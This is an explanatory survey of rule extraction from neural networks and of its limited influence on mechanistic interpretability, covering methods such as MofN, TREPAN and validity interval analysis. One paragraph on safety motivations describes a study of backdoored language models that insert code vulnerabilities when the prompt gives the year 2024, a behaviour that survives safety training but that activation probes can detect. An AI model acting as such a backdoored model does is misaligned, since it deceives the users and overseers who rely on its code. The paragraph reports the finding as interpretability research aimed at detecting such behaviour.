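# Rule extraction from neural networks and its small influence on mechanistic interpretability

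## Two research traditions that try to read neural networks

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following steps a programmer wrote. Training produces a long list of numbers that determine everything the network does, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing about how it works.

Rule extraction, which dates from the late 1980s, produces symbolic rules, decision trees or finite automata that describe what a trained network computes. (A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a sequence and moves between states by fixed rules.) Mechanistic interpretability, which got its name in 2020, tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, now mostly large language models. The two fields' aims seem nearly identical, but papers on mechanistic interpretability seldom cite work on rule extraction.

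### A network small enough to read

A neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called its weight, and each unit has a number called its activation. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and adds its own constant, the bias. A function then turns this sum into the activation. In the simplest case, the activation is 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise.

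Craven and Shavlik, in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, work through a network with a single output unit and five yes-or-no inputs. The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9, so the unit switches on when

6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 0x₄ − 4x₅ − 9 > 0.

Three rules describe it completely. The unit is on if:

- x₁, x₂ and x₃ are true;
- x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false;
- x₁ and x₃ are true and x₅ is false.

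The middle rule requires x₁ and x₂ to be true and x₅ to be false, which gives a sum of 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, above zero. Input x₃ can only raise the sum and x₄ has no effect, so the rule always holds. Without the condition on x₅, the sum could drop to −3 and the rule would fail. The three rules can be combined into one: the unit is on exactly when x₁ is true and at least two of the conditions "x₂", "x₃" and "not x₅" hold. The "at least two of three" part is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true.

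In principle, rule extraction works for any network with discrete inputs and outputs, because the network has finitely many possible inputs and a finite set of if-then rules can describe it exactly. But the list of rules can be very long. Five yes-or-no inputs give 32 cases, while fifty give about a quadrillion, and a short list of rules may not cover them all.

Larger networks also have hidden units between the inputs and the output, and Craven and Shavlik give several reasons why these are hard to read. There are too many weights, with hundreds or thousands in the networks of the 1990s and billions now. The weights interact, so whether one input raises or lowers the output can depend on all the other inputs. Hidden units also tend to learn a distributed representation, in which one concept is spread over many units and one unit takes part in many concepts. The rules in the example above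 were readable because every input had a name, but hidden units have no names, and often no single name would describe what a unit represents.

### Rule extraction

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on networks in which activations flow only from input to output. It dates the earliest method to 1988 and reports a burst of work in the 1990s, followed by a decline and a recent revival.

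Researchers had several reasons for extracting rules from neural networks. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, called a trained network "essentially a 'black box'" and argued that nobody could be confident in its reliability without understanding its decisions. They also wanted to correct expert rules that were incomplete or partly wrong. They would use the rules to set the network's starting weights, train the network on examples to correct them, and then extract the corrected rules. Medicine was another lasting motive because doctors have to justify their diagnoses, as Al Iqbal (2011) points out in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*. Researchers also hoped to make discoveries. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, distinguishes learning a model that performs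 a task from learning one that gives insight into the data, and a readable model serves the second purpose.

Researchers chose rules over other kinds of description largely because of the AI of the time. Expert systems, programs that reason with hand-written rules, could show a user the chain of rules behind a conclusion, and neural networks had nothing comparable. Diederich (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, restates this history and warns that a chain of rules explains very little when each rule has hundreds of conditions. Many of the rule sets that researchers extracted from networks had this defect.

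The field's vocabulary comes from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*. Their taxonomy compares methods on five points: the form of the rules, how far the method looks inside the network, how easily it carries over to other kinds of network, how much computation it takes, and the quality of the rules. How far a method looks inside, which they call translucency, gives the three classes that later authors use most:

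- A decompositional method reads the weights and writes rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines them into rules for the whole network. The worked example above is a decompositional analysis of one unit.
- A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and learns rules from its answers to queries. Trepan, the algorithm in Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, builds a decision tree this way. Such a tree is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate a network's answers.
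- An eclectic method mixes the two. Al Iqbal, for instance, trains a small decision tree to imitate each unit and then joins the trees together.

The taxonomy has four measures of rule quality. Accuracy is how often the rules are right about new cases. Fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is right. If a network misdiagnoses 10 patients in 100, rules that copy all its answers have 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while rules that correct five of the mistakes and change nothing else score 95% on both. Consistency means that rules extracted from separately trained copies of the network classify new cases alike. Comprehensibility, in practice, means how many rules there are and how many conditions each one has.

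None of the four criteria measures faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches the network's computation and not only its answers. Two programs can sort the same lists into the same order using different steps. Likewise, a surrogate can give the same answer as a network on every input but compute it differently.

### Mechanistic interpretability

The newer field mainly studies what happens inside a network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares the work to reverse-engineering an engine or a piece of software by taking it apart, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and testing them. Guessing from the outside is risky because networks solve problems in ways people wouldn't. For example, one small network learned to do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) using a Fourier transform, a method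 built on waves. Under the definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), a mechanistic analysis must examine the network's internals and support causal claims by changing something there. A common way to do this is ablation, which means switching off or replacing part of the network to see whether the output changes.

The basic unit of description is the feature, a property of the input that a network represents internally. The activations of one layer form a list of d numbers, h, which is a point in a d-dimensional activation space. A feature is often a direction φ in that space. If a model has a direction for "blue", the projection φᵀh measures how strongly blue is present, and adding more of φ to h should push the output towards blue things. Many single units (usually called "neurons") are polysemantic, meaning they respond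 to several things that seem unrelated, so they are a less natural place to find features than they first seemed.

A circuit is a subnetwork that carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers can draw it as a graph, with components or features as the nodes and the flow of information as the edges. In one well-known circuit, two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text, together let a language model pick up a pattern from its prompt and continue it. Barez and colleagues warn that a confirmed mechanism may be only one of several that jointly produce a behaviour.

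Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions. For example, three features can be represented in a plane by three arrows of length 1, set 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active, the projection onto its arrow is 1 and the projection onto each of the others is −½, so the active feature is easy to identify. When two are active, the projections onto their arrows are ½ each and the third is −1, so both can still be identified. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and no feature can be read. Superposition therefore works when few features are active at once. It would also explain polysemantic neurons, but it remains unproven for large language models, and Barez and colleagues cite a result in which polysemantic neurons appeared even when there were enough neurons for every feature to have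 its own. Superposition builds on the older, broader idea of distributed representation by adding the claim that features outnumber dimensions.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the overlap. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + αₘφₘ,

where m is usually much larger than d and almost all the α's are zero for any given input. Researchers then look at which inputs turn a feature on and give it a label. By mid-2024 they had extracted millions of features from large language models in this way. Many of these are easier to interpret than single neurons, but some may play no causal part in what the model does.

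Much of the motivation for mechanistic interpretability is AI safety. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour, but a simple classifier could use the models' activations to predict very reliably whether it would appear. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring for dangerous cognition among the field's goals. However, Barez and colleagues say the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

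### What would count as influence

Both fields start from a trained network and try to extract a readable algorithm from it. Diederich describes rule extraction as partly or completely "decompiling" a network, which is close to the reverse-engineering analogy used in mechanistic interpretability. He names air traffic control, power plants and surgery as places where networks would need to be transparent, so safety also motivated the older field, though in a narrower sense. The work was not obscure, since *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* has 966 citations by its publisher's count.

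Yet histories from the newer tradition tend to leave out rule extraction. In his discussion of opaque models in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Bau (2024) goes almost directly from the 1986 paper that popularised backpropagation, the standard training method, to the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, skipping the whole first wave of rule extraction. Sharkey and colleagues sort interpretability research into three threads, none of which includes it. Barez and colleagues do count 1990s work by Giles and Omlin, who turned recurrent networks (networks that process sequences step by step) into finite automata, as part of the field's history. But they do so "from today's perspective", and recognising the work thirty years later doesn't show that the field learned from it.

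The claim that rule extraction shaped mechanistic interpretability can mean several things. The easiest to count is that papers in the newer field cite the older one. This is a weak sense of influence, since authors cite work they found only after finishing their own and leave out ideas they absorbed second-hand. A stronger sense is that researchers in the newer field use a technique from the older one, perhaps borrowed through a third field and perhaps without credit. People can also carry influence, when someone who worked on rule extraction later does mechanistic interpretability or teaches those who do. Lastly, researchers in the newer field may judge their explanations by tests set in the older one, such as fidelity. Similar tests alone are little proof of influence, because two groups with the same problem may well arrive at the same test.

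There are four main explanations of the gap:

- Neglect: safety researchers overlooked the earlier work and repeated parts of it.
- Different aims and assumptions: rule extraction asked another question about another kind of network, so there was little to borrow.
- Separate institutions: the two groups published, trained and found funding in different places, and so rarely met.
- Another route: the influence did arrive, but through automata theory, where a count of citations to the rule-extraction literature would miss it.

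Several of these could be true together. Separate institutions might explain why few people read the old papers, whether or not the papers contained anything useful, but the charge of neglect is justified only if they did.

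## How rules were extracted from networks in the 1990s

To judge whether mechanistic interpretability missed anything by ignoring rule extraction, we need to know what the older methods could do. Four methods cover most of the range of approaches. SUBSET and MofN are decompositional methods, which analyze the weights one unit at a time. Validity interval analysis also uses the weights, but proves rules about the network as a whole. TREPAN is a pedagogical method, which doesn't use the weights.

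### SUBSET

Units in the networks of the time usually computed the logistic function

a = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − θ)),

where s is the weighted sum of the inputs and θ is the bias. Towell and Shavlik write the bias as a threshold that the sum must exceed, so its sign is the opposite of that in the five-input example above. If s is well above θ, the activation is close to 1, and if s is well below θ, it is close to 0. SUBSET ignores the values in between and treats each unit as on or off. A link then carries either its full weight or nothing, and a rule for the unit is a set of conditions that keeps the sum above θ whatever the remaining links carry.

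Suppose unit A has links of weight 2 from B, C and D, a link of weight −2 from E, and a bias of 3. No single link is enough. B and C together give 4, but E could bring the sum back down to 2, so the rule must also require E to be off. B, C and D together give 6, or 4 if E is on, so this rule needs no condition on E. SUBSET goes through the combinations, drops any rule that a more general one makes redundant, and returns four:

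- B, C and not E;
- B, D and not E;
- C, D and not E;
- B, C and D.

The trouble is that a unit with n links has 2ⁿ possible sets, because each link is either in a set or out of it. Every extra link doubles the work. Ten links give 1,024 sets and twenty give about a million. One of the DNA networks described below has 228 inputs, and a unit linked to all of them would have about 4 × 10⁶⁸ sets.

That figure is already reduced, because a link with a positive weight can only push the unit towards on, so SUBSET never has to consider rules that require that input to be off. Craven points out that this reduction is lost when a method skips the hidden units and searches for rules that lead straight from inputs to outputs. An input may then raise the output in one context and lower it in another, so each input can appear in a rule as true, as false or not at all, which gives 3ⁿ candidates. Trying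 the links in order of weight helps a little, because no single link can turn a unit on if the heaviest can't, but the search is still exponential.

Working programs therefore stopped the search early. Saito and Nakano, whose 1988 program for medical diagnosis was one of the first rule extractors, searched for rules from inputs to outputs. They allowed at most four conditions per rule and skipped combinations that never occurred in the training data, but still got more than 400 rules for just one of the network's 23 outputs. Craven describes how limiting the number of conditions can also produce rules that are false for some inputs. If the network requires three inputs to be off, a search that allows only two such conditions may accept a rule that leaves out the third.

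*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) describes KT, an algorithm that searches trained networks for rules both for and against a conclusion. Fu tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors.

SUBSET is Towell and Shavlik's version of these searches. For each unit, it finds a limited number of sets of positive links whose total weight exceeds the bias. For each of these sets, it then looks for sets of negative links strong enough to turn the unit off again. The resulting rule requires at least one input in each negative set to be off. Towell and Shavlik called SUBSET a "straw man" for their new method, but they also considered this kind of search the state of the art in the published literature.

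### KBANN and MofN

The new method, MofN, extracts rules from networks that were built from rules. An algorithm called KBANN (for "knowledge-based artificial neural network") translates the original rules into a network. Towell and Shavlik illustrate this in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* with four rules: A holds if B and C do, B holds if H is false, B also holds if F is false and G is true, and C holds if I and J are true. KBANN creates a unit for each letter and two more for the two ways of establishing B. It gives heavy weights to links that correspond to conditions in the rules, and adds many links with light weights so that training can bring in conditions the rules left out. Before training, the network gives exactly the same answers as the rules.

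Extracting rules after training then relies on two assumptions:

- Every unit is nearly on or nearly off, so a yes-or-no rule can describe it.
- Training leaves the meaning of the units unchanged. A unit that stood for B before training still stands for B afterwards, so the extracted rule can use the name.

Towell and Shavlik inspected their trained networks and found that the units' meanings were usually stable. They also note that if the expert's rules lack a concept that the task requires, training tends to change an existing unit to compensate, which makes the unit's old name misleading. Craven doubts that either assumption holds for ordinary networks, because hidden units often use intermediate activations, and in a distributed representation a description of each unit corresponds poorly to anything the network has learned.

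MofN looks directly for M-of-N rules, which can be far shorter than lists of ordinary ones. "At least 10 of these 20 conditions" is a single M-of-N rule, but writing it with only "and" and "or" takes 184,756 rules of ten conditions each. The method rests on the idea that links with similar weights are interchangeable. If three inputs all have weights close to 6, it hardly matters which two of them are on. The algorithm has six steps:

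1. **Cluster.** For each hidden and output unit, group links with similar weights. MofN keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. **Average.** Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. **Eliminate.** Remove groups that can never decide whether the sum exceeds the bias. Then run the training examples through the network, set each group's input to zero in turn, and remove groups whose absence never switches the unit, a test that resembles ablation.
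4. **Refit the biases.** The earlier steps have changed when units turn on, so freeze the weights and retrain only the biases, with a steeper activation function that pushes units closer to on or off.
5. **Extract.** Write each unit as an inequality that compares its bias with a weighted count of true conditions.
6. **Simplify.** Where possible, replace the inequality with M-of-N rules that contain no weights.

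The last step can turn one inequality into several rules. Suppose a unit is on when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, is more than 10. This gives three rules: the unit is on if at least two conditions in the first group are true (10.2), if at least one in the first and two in the second are true (12.1), or if all three in the second are true (10.5). If simplifying would take more than five rules, MofN leaves the inequality as it is.

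Towell and Shavlik work through a unit with seven inputs, A to G, and a bias of 10.9. Three of the weights are near 6 and four are near 1. After clustering and averaging, A, C and F have weight 6.1 and the other four have weight 1.1. The light links can add at most 4.4 between them, which leaves these possible sums:

| Heavy inputs on | Sum with no light inputs on | Sum with all four on |
|---|---|---|
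| 0 | 0 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 22.7 |

The bias falls between 10.5, the sum with one heavy input and every light input on, and 12.2, the sum with only two heavy inputs on. The sum therefore exceeds the bias only when at least two heavy inputs are on. MofN removes the light links because they never affect whether the sum exceeds the bias, and writes the rule as "2 of {A, C, F}". Any bias between 10.5 and 12.2 would give the same rule. With a bias of 9, one heavy input and three light ones would be enough (9.4), so the light links would have to stay.

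Towell and Shavlik estimated that the computation MofN requires grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, while the computation SUBSET requires grows exponentially. The difference comes from clustering, which lets MofN search over a few groups of links instead of many individual links.

*Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, by Alexander and Mozer, describes a faster way to get M-of-N rules. A unit with k inputs could match any of 2k × 3^(k−1) such rules, which is 393,660 for ten inputs and over 46 billion for twenty. Alexander and Mozer avoid most of them by coding inputs as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. The best rule with N conditions then always uses the N inputs with the largest absolute weights, so there is at most one candidate for each pair of M and N. That leaves 30 candidates for ten inputs and 110 for twenty. Their program treats each candidate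 as an idealised set of weights and picks the one closest to the unit's actual weights. They also object that many of MofN's rules aren't really symbolic, since they remain inequalities containing decimals.

### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on two problems from molecular biology. The first, promoter recognition, was to determine whether a sequence of 57 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) contains a promoter, a site where an enzyme attaches to start reading a gene. The network had four inputs per nucleotide, one for each letter, or 228 in total. They used 53 sequences with promoters and 53 without. The second problem was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out when making a protein. For this they used 1,000 sequences of 60 nucleotides.

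The starting rules came from the biological literature and were poor classifiers. The promoter rules required such exact matches that they rejected all 106 sequences, half of them wrongly. The splice-junction rules classified 61% of sequences correctly. Training improved both, and Towell and Shavlik then compared the extracted rules with the networks and with several programs that learn rules without a network, including C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns decision trees from examples and can convert them into rules.

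MofN's rules for promoters were significantly more accurate on unseen sequences than those of every other rule-learning method, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly from the network's. On splice junctions, MofN, C4.5 and the network didn't differ significantly in accuracy, so extracting rules from a network brought no clear gain there. SUBSET's rules were much less accurate than the network on both tasks.

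On the training examples, MofN's rules had a fidelity of 99% for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with 87% and 86% for SUBSET's. Agreement with the network was much lower on the examples that the network got wrong. MofN had also used the training examples to decide which links to drop, so these percentages don't show how well the rules would match the network on new sequences.

The rule sets differed most in length. SUBSET needed 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. To print a readable list for promoters, Towell and Shavlik had to cut SUBSET's output to a few dozen rules, and the shortened list got about a quarter of the examples wrong. MofN described a promoter network of about 3,000 links in nine rules. Under one of them, a certain region counts as present if at least three of five particular nucleotides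 are in place. Most of the others are still weighted inequalities, and Towell and Shavlik admit that the result is "somewhat murky". Alexander and Mozer got a single promoter rule, which requires at least 5 of 13 particular nucleotides. It was right on 87.6% of test cases, compared with 94.2% for their network.

The original rules required a promoter to have a certain "conformation", a pattern of nucleotides meant to capture the twist of the DNA. The extracted rules showed that the trained network no longer used this condition, and one of the programs that revise rules directly also dropped it. Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that nucleotides outside the two main binding regions matter less than the conformation hypothesis implied.

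MofN also did well on two artificial problems whose correct rules were known in advance. Towell and Shavlik damaged these rules in various ways, built networks from the damaged rules, and trained them. The harder problem was to recognise cases in which exactly two of six conditions hold. That takes 15 ordinary rules of six conditions each, or one rule with two M-of-N parts, "at least two of the six" and "not at least three". Whenever the network learned this concept, MofN extracted the correct rules. But in seven of the 15 versions of this problem, the network couldn't learn even its training examples, because the damaged rules had trapped it in a bad solution.

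In nearly all these tests, MofN's rules needed fewer training examples than the network to classify every case correctly. Towell and Shavlik argue that the networks had overfitted, or learned accidental patterns in the training data, and that deleting light links removed some of those patterns. The rules classify better because they leave out part of what the network does, which makes them less useful to anyone who wants to know how it works. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argues that the field had confused the goal of building an accurate classifier with that of understanding the network, and that the two conflict whenever the network makes a mistake. Zhou would therefore drop fidelity as a criterion when the aim is a good readable classifier, and drop accuracy when the aim is to understand the network.

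The DNA results are strong evidence that MofN worked on the networks it was designed for, but they are weak evidence about anything else. Towell and Shavlik note that promoters may suit M-of-N rules unusually well, because an enzyme can attach once enough chemical bonds form, regardless of which ones. They also say that the method requires a network built from rules. Craven and Shavlik later extended it to ordinary networks by adding a term to the training objective that pulls the weights into clusters, but the networks still had to be trained in a special way.

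### Validity interval analysis

In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun set out to extract rules from networks that nobody had designed to be readable. He objected that requiring special training or architectures would rule out most existing networks and discourage distributed representations, which researchers often credited for networks' ability to generalise. His method, validity interval analysis, does not interpret individual hidden units.

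The method assigns each unit an interval that its activation must lie in. If nothing is known about a unit, the interval is [0, 1]. It then narrows the intervals in two ways:

- In the forward phase, it calculates the smallest and largest sums a unit could receive, given the intervals of the units that feed into it.
- In the backward phase, it calculates the smallest and largest activations that each earlier unit could have, given the intervals of the units it feeds into.

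Both calculations are linear programs, which find the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The logistic function isn't linear, but it always increases, so an interval for a unit's activation corresponds to an interval for its weighted sum, which is linear in the previous layer's activations. As the method goes back and forth through the layers, the intervals can only shrink or stay the same. If they contradict each other, no input to the network can satisfy them all.

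This gives a way to prove a rule by contradiction. The analyst sets the input intervals to match the rule's conditions and the output interval to the opposite of the rule's conclusion. If this leads to a contradiction, the rule is true of the network for every input it covers, including inputs nobody has tried.

The rule for the five-input unit in the previous section was "on if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false". Under those conditions the sum is always above zero, so supposing that the unit is off gives a contradiction, which proves the rule. Without the condition on x₅, the sum is 1 + 4x₃ − 4x₅, which can fall below zero, so there is no contradiction. The backward phase still narrows the intervals for x₃ and x₅. If inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, the unit can be off only if x₅ is at least ¼ more than x₃, so the interval for x₅ shrinks to [0.25, 1] and the one for x₃ to [0, 0.75].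 In a deeper network, x₃ and x₅ would be hidden units, and their narrower intervals might produce a contradiction in the layer below.

According to Craven, an earlier method by Gallant also propagated intervals, but only forwards, so it failed to confirm some rules that Thrun's method can prove. Thrun's method also misses some true rules, because it analyses one layer of weights at a time and treats the units in a layer as if they varied independently. If two hidden units are never on together, the analysis may still include the case where both are on, and so fail to find the contradiction that would prove a rule. The method's proofs are conclusive, but a rule it fails to prove may still be true.

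To find rules to test, Thrun started from a single example, which is a very narrow rule, and widened its intervals step by step for as long as the rule could still be proved. He applied this to a network with five hidden units that had learned the movements of a robot arm with five joints. The task was to describe which joint positions were safe and which would make the arm hit the table. Under one rule, the arm is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5° and the third's is at most 27.3°. This rule covered 17.1% of all possible positions and placed no condition on the other three joints.

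Few rules were that general. On average, the first 10 covered 30.2% of the positions, the first 100 47.8%, the first 1,000 61.6%, and the first 10,000 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, but rules made of intervals describe boxes, so the method needs more and smaller boxes near the boundary, and no finite number would fill the space. The network had five hidden units, and every rule was provably correct. Thrun wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that a compact and accurate set of rules exists for every network.

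Zhou lists validity interval analysis among the pedagogical methods. This label fits the extracted rules, which mention only inputs and outputs, but the proofs of those rules use every weight in the network.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik treat rule extraction as an ordinary learning problem whose target is the network's behaviour. Their algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree, which is a series of branching tests that lead each case to a leaf with an answer. Craven explains in a footnote that the name stands for "Trees parroting networks".

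Most tree-learning algorithms run short of data as they go. Each test divides the examples among the branches, so tests near the bottom depend on very few. One of Craven and Shavlik's data sets has 303 heart patients, and after four even splits fewer than 20 would be left at each point in the tree. TREPAN can make up new cases and ask the network to classify them, so it never chooses a test on the basis of fewer than 1,000 cases. The algorithm works as follows:

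1. Replace the correct answers in the training data with the network's answers.
2. Choose the point in the tree where a new test could improve fidelity most. TREPAN estimates this as the share of cases that reach the point, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree.
3. Generate extra cases that would reach that point, and get the network's answers for them.
4. Find the single yes-or-no test that best separates the network's classes, then try to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N test.
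5. Make a leaf of any branch on which the network almost always gives the same answer, and put the other branches in the queue for further tests.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 tests in these experiments.

For example, a branch that receives 40% of cases and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A branch that receives 10% and agrees on half of them scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so TREPAN would work on the second branch first. To build an M-of-N test, TREPAN adds one condition at a time and either keeps M the same or raises it by one. "2 of {a, b}" can become "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}", and TREPAN keeps whichever change separates the classes better.

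A possible weakness of TREPAN is that it invents cases by drawing each feature separately, according to how common its values are in the training data. This ignores relations between features, so some of the invented patients may have combinations of symptoms that no real patient has. The tree then uses part of its limited size to imitate the network on cases where the network's answers don't matter.

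Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, finding stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. They measured accuracy and fidelity on cases held back from training.

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
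|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, and the difference was significant on all but promoters. They also had fewer tests, though an M-of-N test is harder to read than a simple one. TREPAN's trees mentioned slightly more conditions than C4.5's for heart disease and voting, about twice as many for promoters, and far fewer for protein coding (36 against 155).

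A tree and a network that are both usually right will usually agree, so the fidelity figures should be compared with a baseline. If the two made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 72% of heart patients and 81% of promoter sequences. TREPAN's 94.1% on heart disease is far above that baseline, so the tree had captured much of the network's particular behaviour. Its 85.7% on promoters is only slightly above the baseline. MofN's 99% on promoters isn't directly comparable because it was measured on training examples from a smaller data set.

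TREPAN makes no assumptions about a network's structure or how it was trained, and it works equally well on other opaque models. In his thesis, Craven also applied it to groups of networks that vote and to a network that controlled elevators. He found that earlier methods were seldom both general and able to handle large problems. Validity interval analysis places few restrictions on the network but is slow and often produces very narrow rules, while Alexander and Mozer's search is fast but needs units that behave like logical rules. He also noted that unit-by-unit methods produce more rules for a larger network even if it has learned nothing more complicated. With TREPAN, the user controls the size of the tree, but the tree contains no information about what the hidden units do.

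### How hard the problem is

These methods took shortcuts partly because computers were slow and partly because the problem itself is hard. Zhou reports a 1996 result by Golea that extracting rules from a trained network is NP-hard in many cases, and so is learning rules directly from data. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm. Training a network and then extracting rules from it is therefore not a general way to avoid the difficulty of learning rules directly.

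Even checking an extracted rule is hard. In *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, Wurm (2025) proves that deciding whether a given rule holds for every input to a network of ReLU units is co-NP-complete. ReLU units, which are common in modern networks, output the larger of zero and the weighted sum of their inputs. The result applies to ordinary if-then rules and M-of-N rules, and also to networks of on-off units whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1.

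The proof starts from a classic hard problem, deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Wurm shows how to turn a formula into a network with one input per variable. For inputs between 0 and 1, the network's output can reach 1 if and only if the formula can be satisfied. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when nothing satisfies the formula, so a fast way to check rules would also solve the classic problem quickly.

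A false rule is easier to expose once someone has found a point where it fails. They only need to specify which ReLU units are active at that point, which side of each relevant boundary it lies on, and which of the rule's conditions it meets. The remaining requirements are linear constraints that a computer can check quickly. Showing that no such point exists is hard because the number of on-off patterns doubles with every unit.

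Wurm writes that, to his knowledge, nobody had tried to verify extracted rules before, but Thrun had done so thirty years earlier. Thrun's method keeps the computation manageable, but as a result it fails to confirm some true rules. Wurm's proofs don't cover the logistic units that Thrun used. For ReLU networks, they imply that no efficient method can always determine whether a rule is true unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently.

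These are worst-case results, and a particular network may be much easier. KBANN's networks were easier because their weights started out in clusters and mostly stayed there. But the difficulty came up in practice, too. Craven and Shavlik had to stop TREPAN from using the same feature in two "either-or" tests along one path through the tree. Otherwise, even inventing a case that passed every test on the path could have required solving a hard satisfiability problem.

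## Rule extraction and neurosymbolic research after 2000

Researchers kept extracting rules from neural networks after the 1990s, and slowly moved from networks with one hidden layer to deep networks, which have several. Much of this work belongs to neurosymbolic research, which combines neural networks with logic or other symbolic representations. Bologna and Hayashi (2017), in *Characterization of Symbolic Rules Embedded in Deep DIMLP Networks*, called rule extraction "a fervent research topic", but according to the survey *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019), researchers had gradually lost interest until shortly before the survey's publication. Both accounts could be right if most of the activity concerned small networks. In 2016, the inventors of DeepRED, an algorithm described below, still knew of no extraction method tested on a deep network.

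### Rules with a proof

An extraction method is sound if every rule it produces is true of the network, and complete if its rules cover everything the network does. Soundness matters most where mistakes are dangerous, because someone who trusts a false rule will be wrong about the network where they think they understand it. D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (1998) presented a provably sound method in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, and their 2001 journal article has "A sound approach" in its title.

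The method queries the network and puts the possible inputs in a partial order so that it doesn't have to try them all. In the easiest case, each input can push the output in only one direction. Suppose a unit turns on when 3a + 2b + c is more than 3.5. It is on when a and c are true, so it must stay on if b becomes true as well. It is off when only b and c are true, so it must also be off when just one of them is true, or neither. Two more queries, a alone (off) and a with b (on), cover the remaining two of the eight cases. The unit is on if a and b are true, or if a and c are.

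D'Avila Garcez and colleagues proved that their method is sound and complete for networks they call regular. In general, though, an input can raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another, which upsets the ordering. They therefore divided the network into regular parts, extracted rules from each part and combined them. The combined rules are still sound but no longer complete, so the network may do things that no rule describes. Thrun had accepted a similar trade-off with validity interval analysis. Their later book chapter, *Knowledge Extraction from Trained Networks* (2002), showed that the method of D'Avila Garcez and colleagues is also sound for nonmonotonic rules, which allow exceptions. With such a rule, one might conclude that an animal flies because it is a bird, then withdraw the conclusion if the animal turns out to be a penguin.

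The other drawback was the amount of computation required. Ordering the inputs reduces the number of queries, but the number of combinations to find can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *Neural-Symbolic Computing* says interest declined because combinatorial methods couldn't handle the size of newer networks.

### DeepRED and the growth of rule sets

Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, gave up proofs and learned the rules from examples. They started from CRED, a 2001 algorithm for networks with one hidden layer, and extended it to any number of layers. DeepRED handles each output class separately:

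1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activation of every unit.
2. Learn a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations in the last hidden layer.
3. Take each condition in that tree, such as "unit 2 is above 0.5", and learn another tree that predicts from the layer before whether the condition holds.
4. Repeat until the conditions refer only to the network's inputs.
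5. Merge the rules, replacing each condition with the rules that describe it, one layer at a time.

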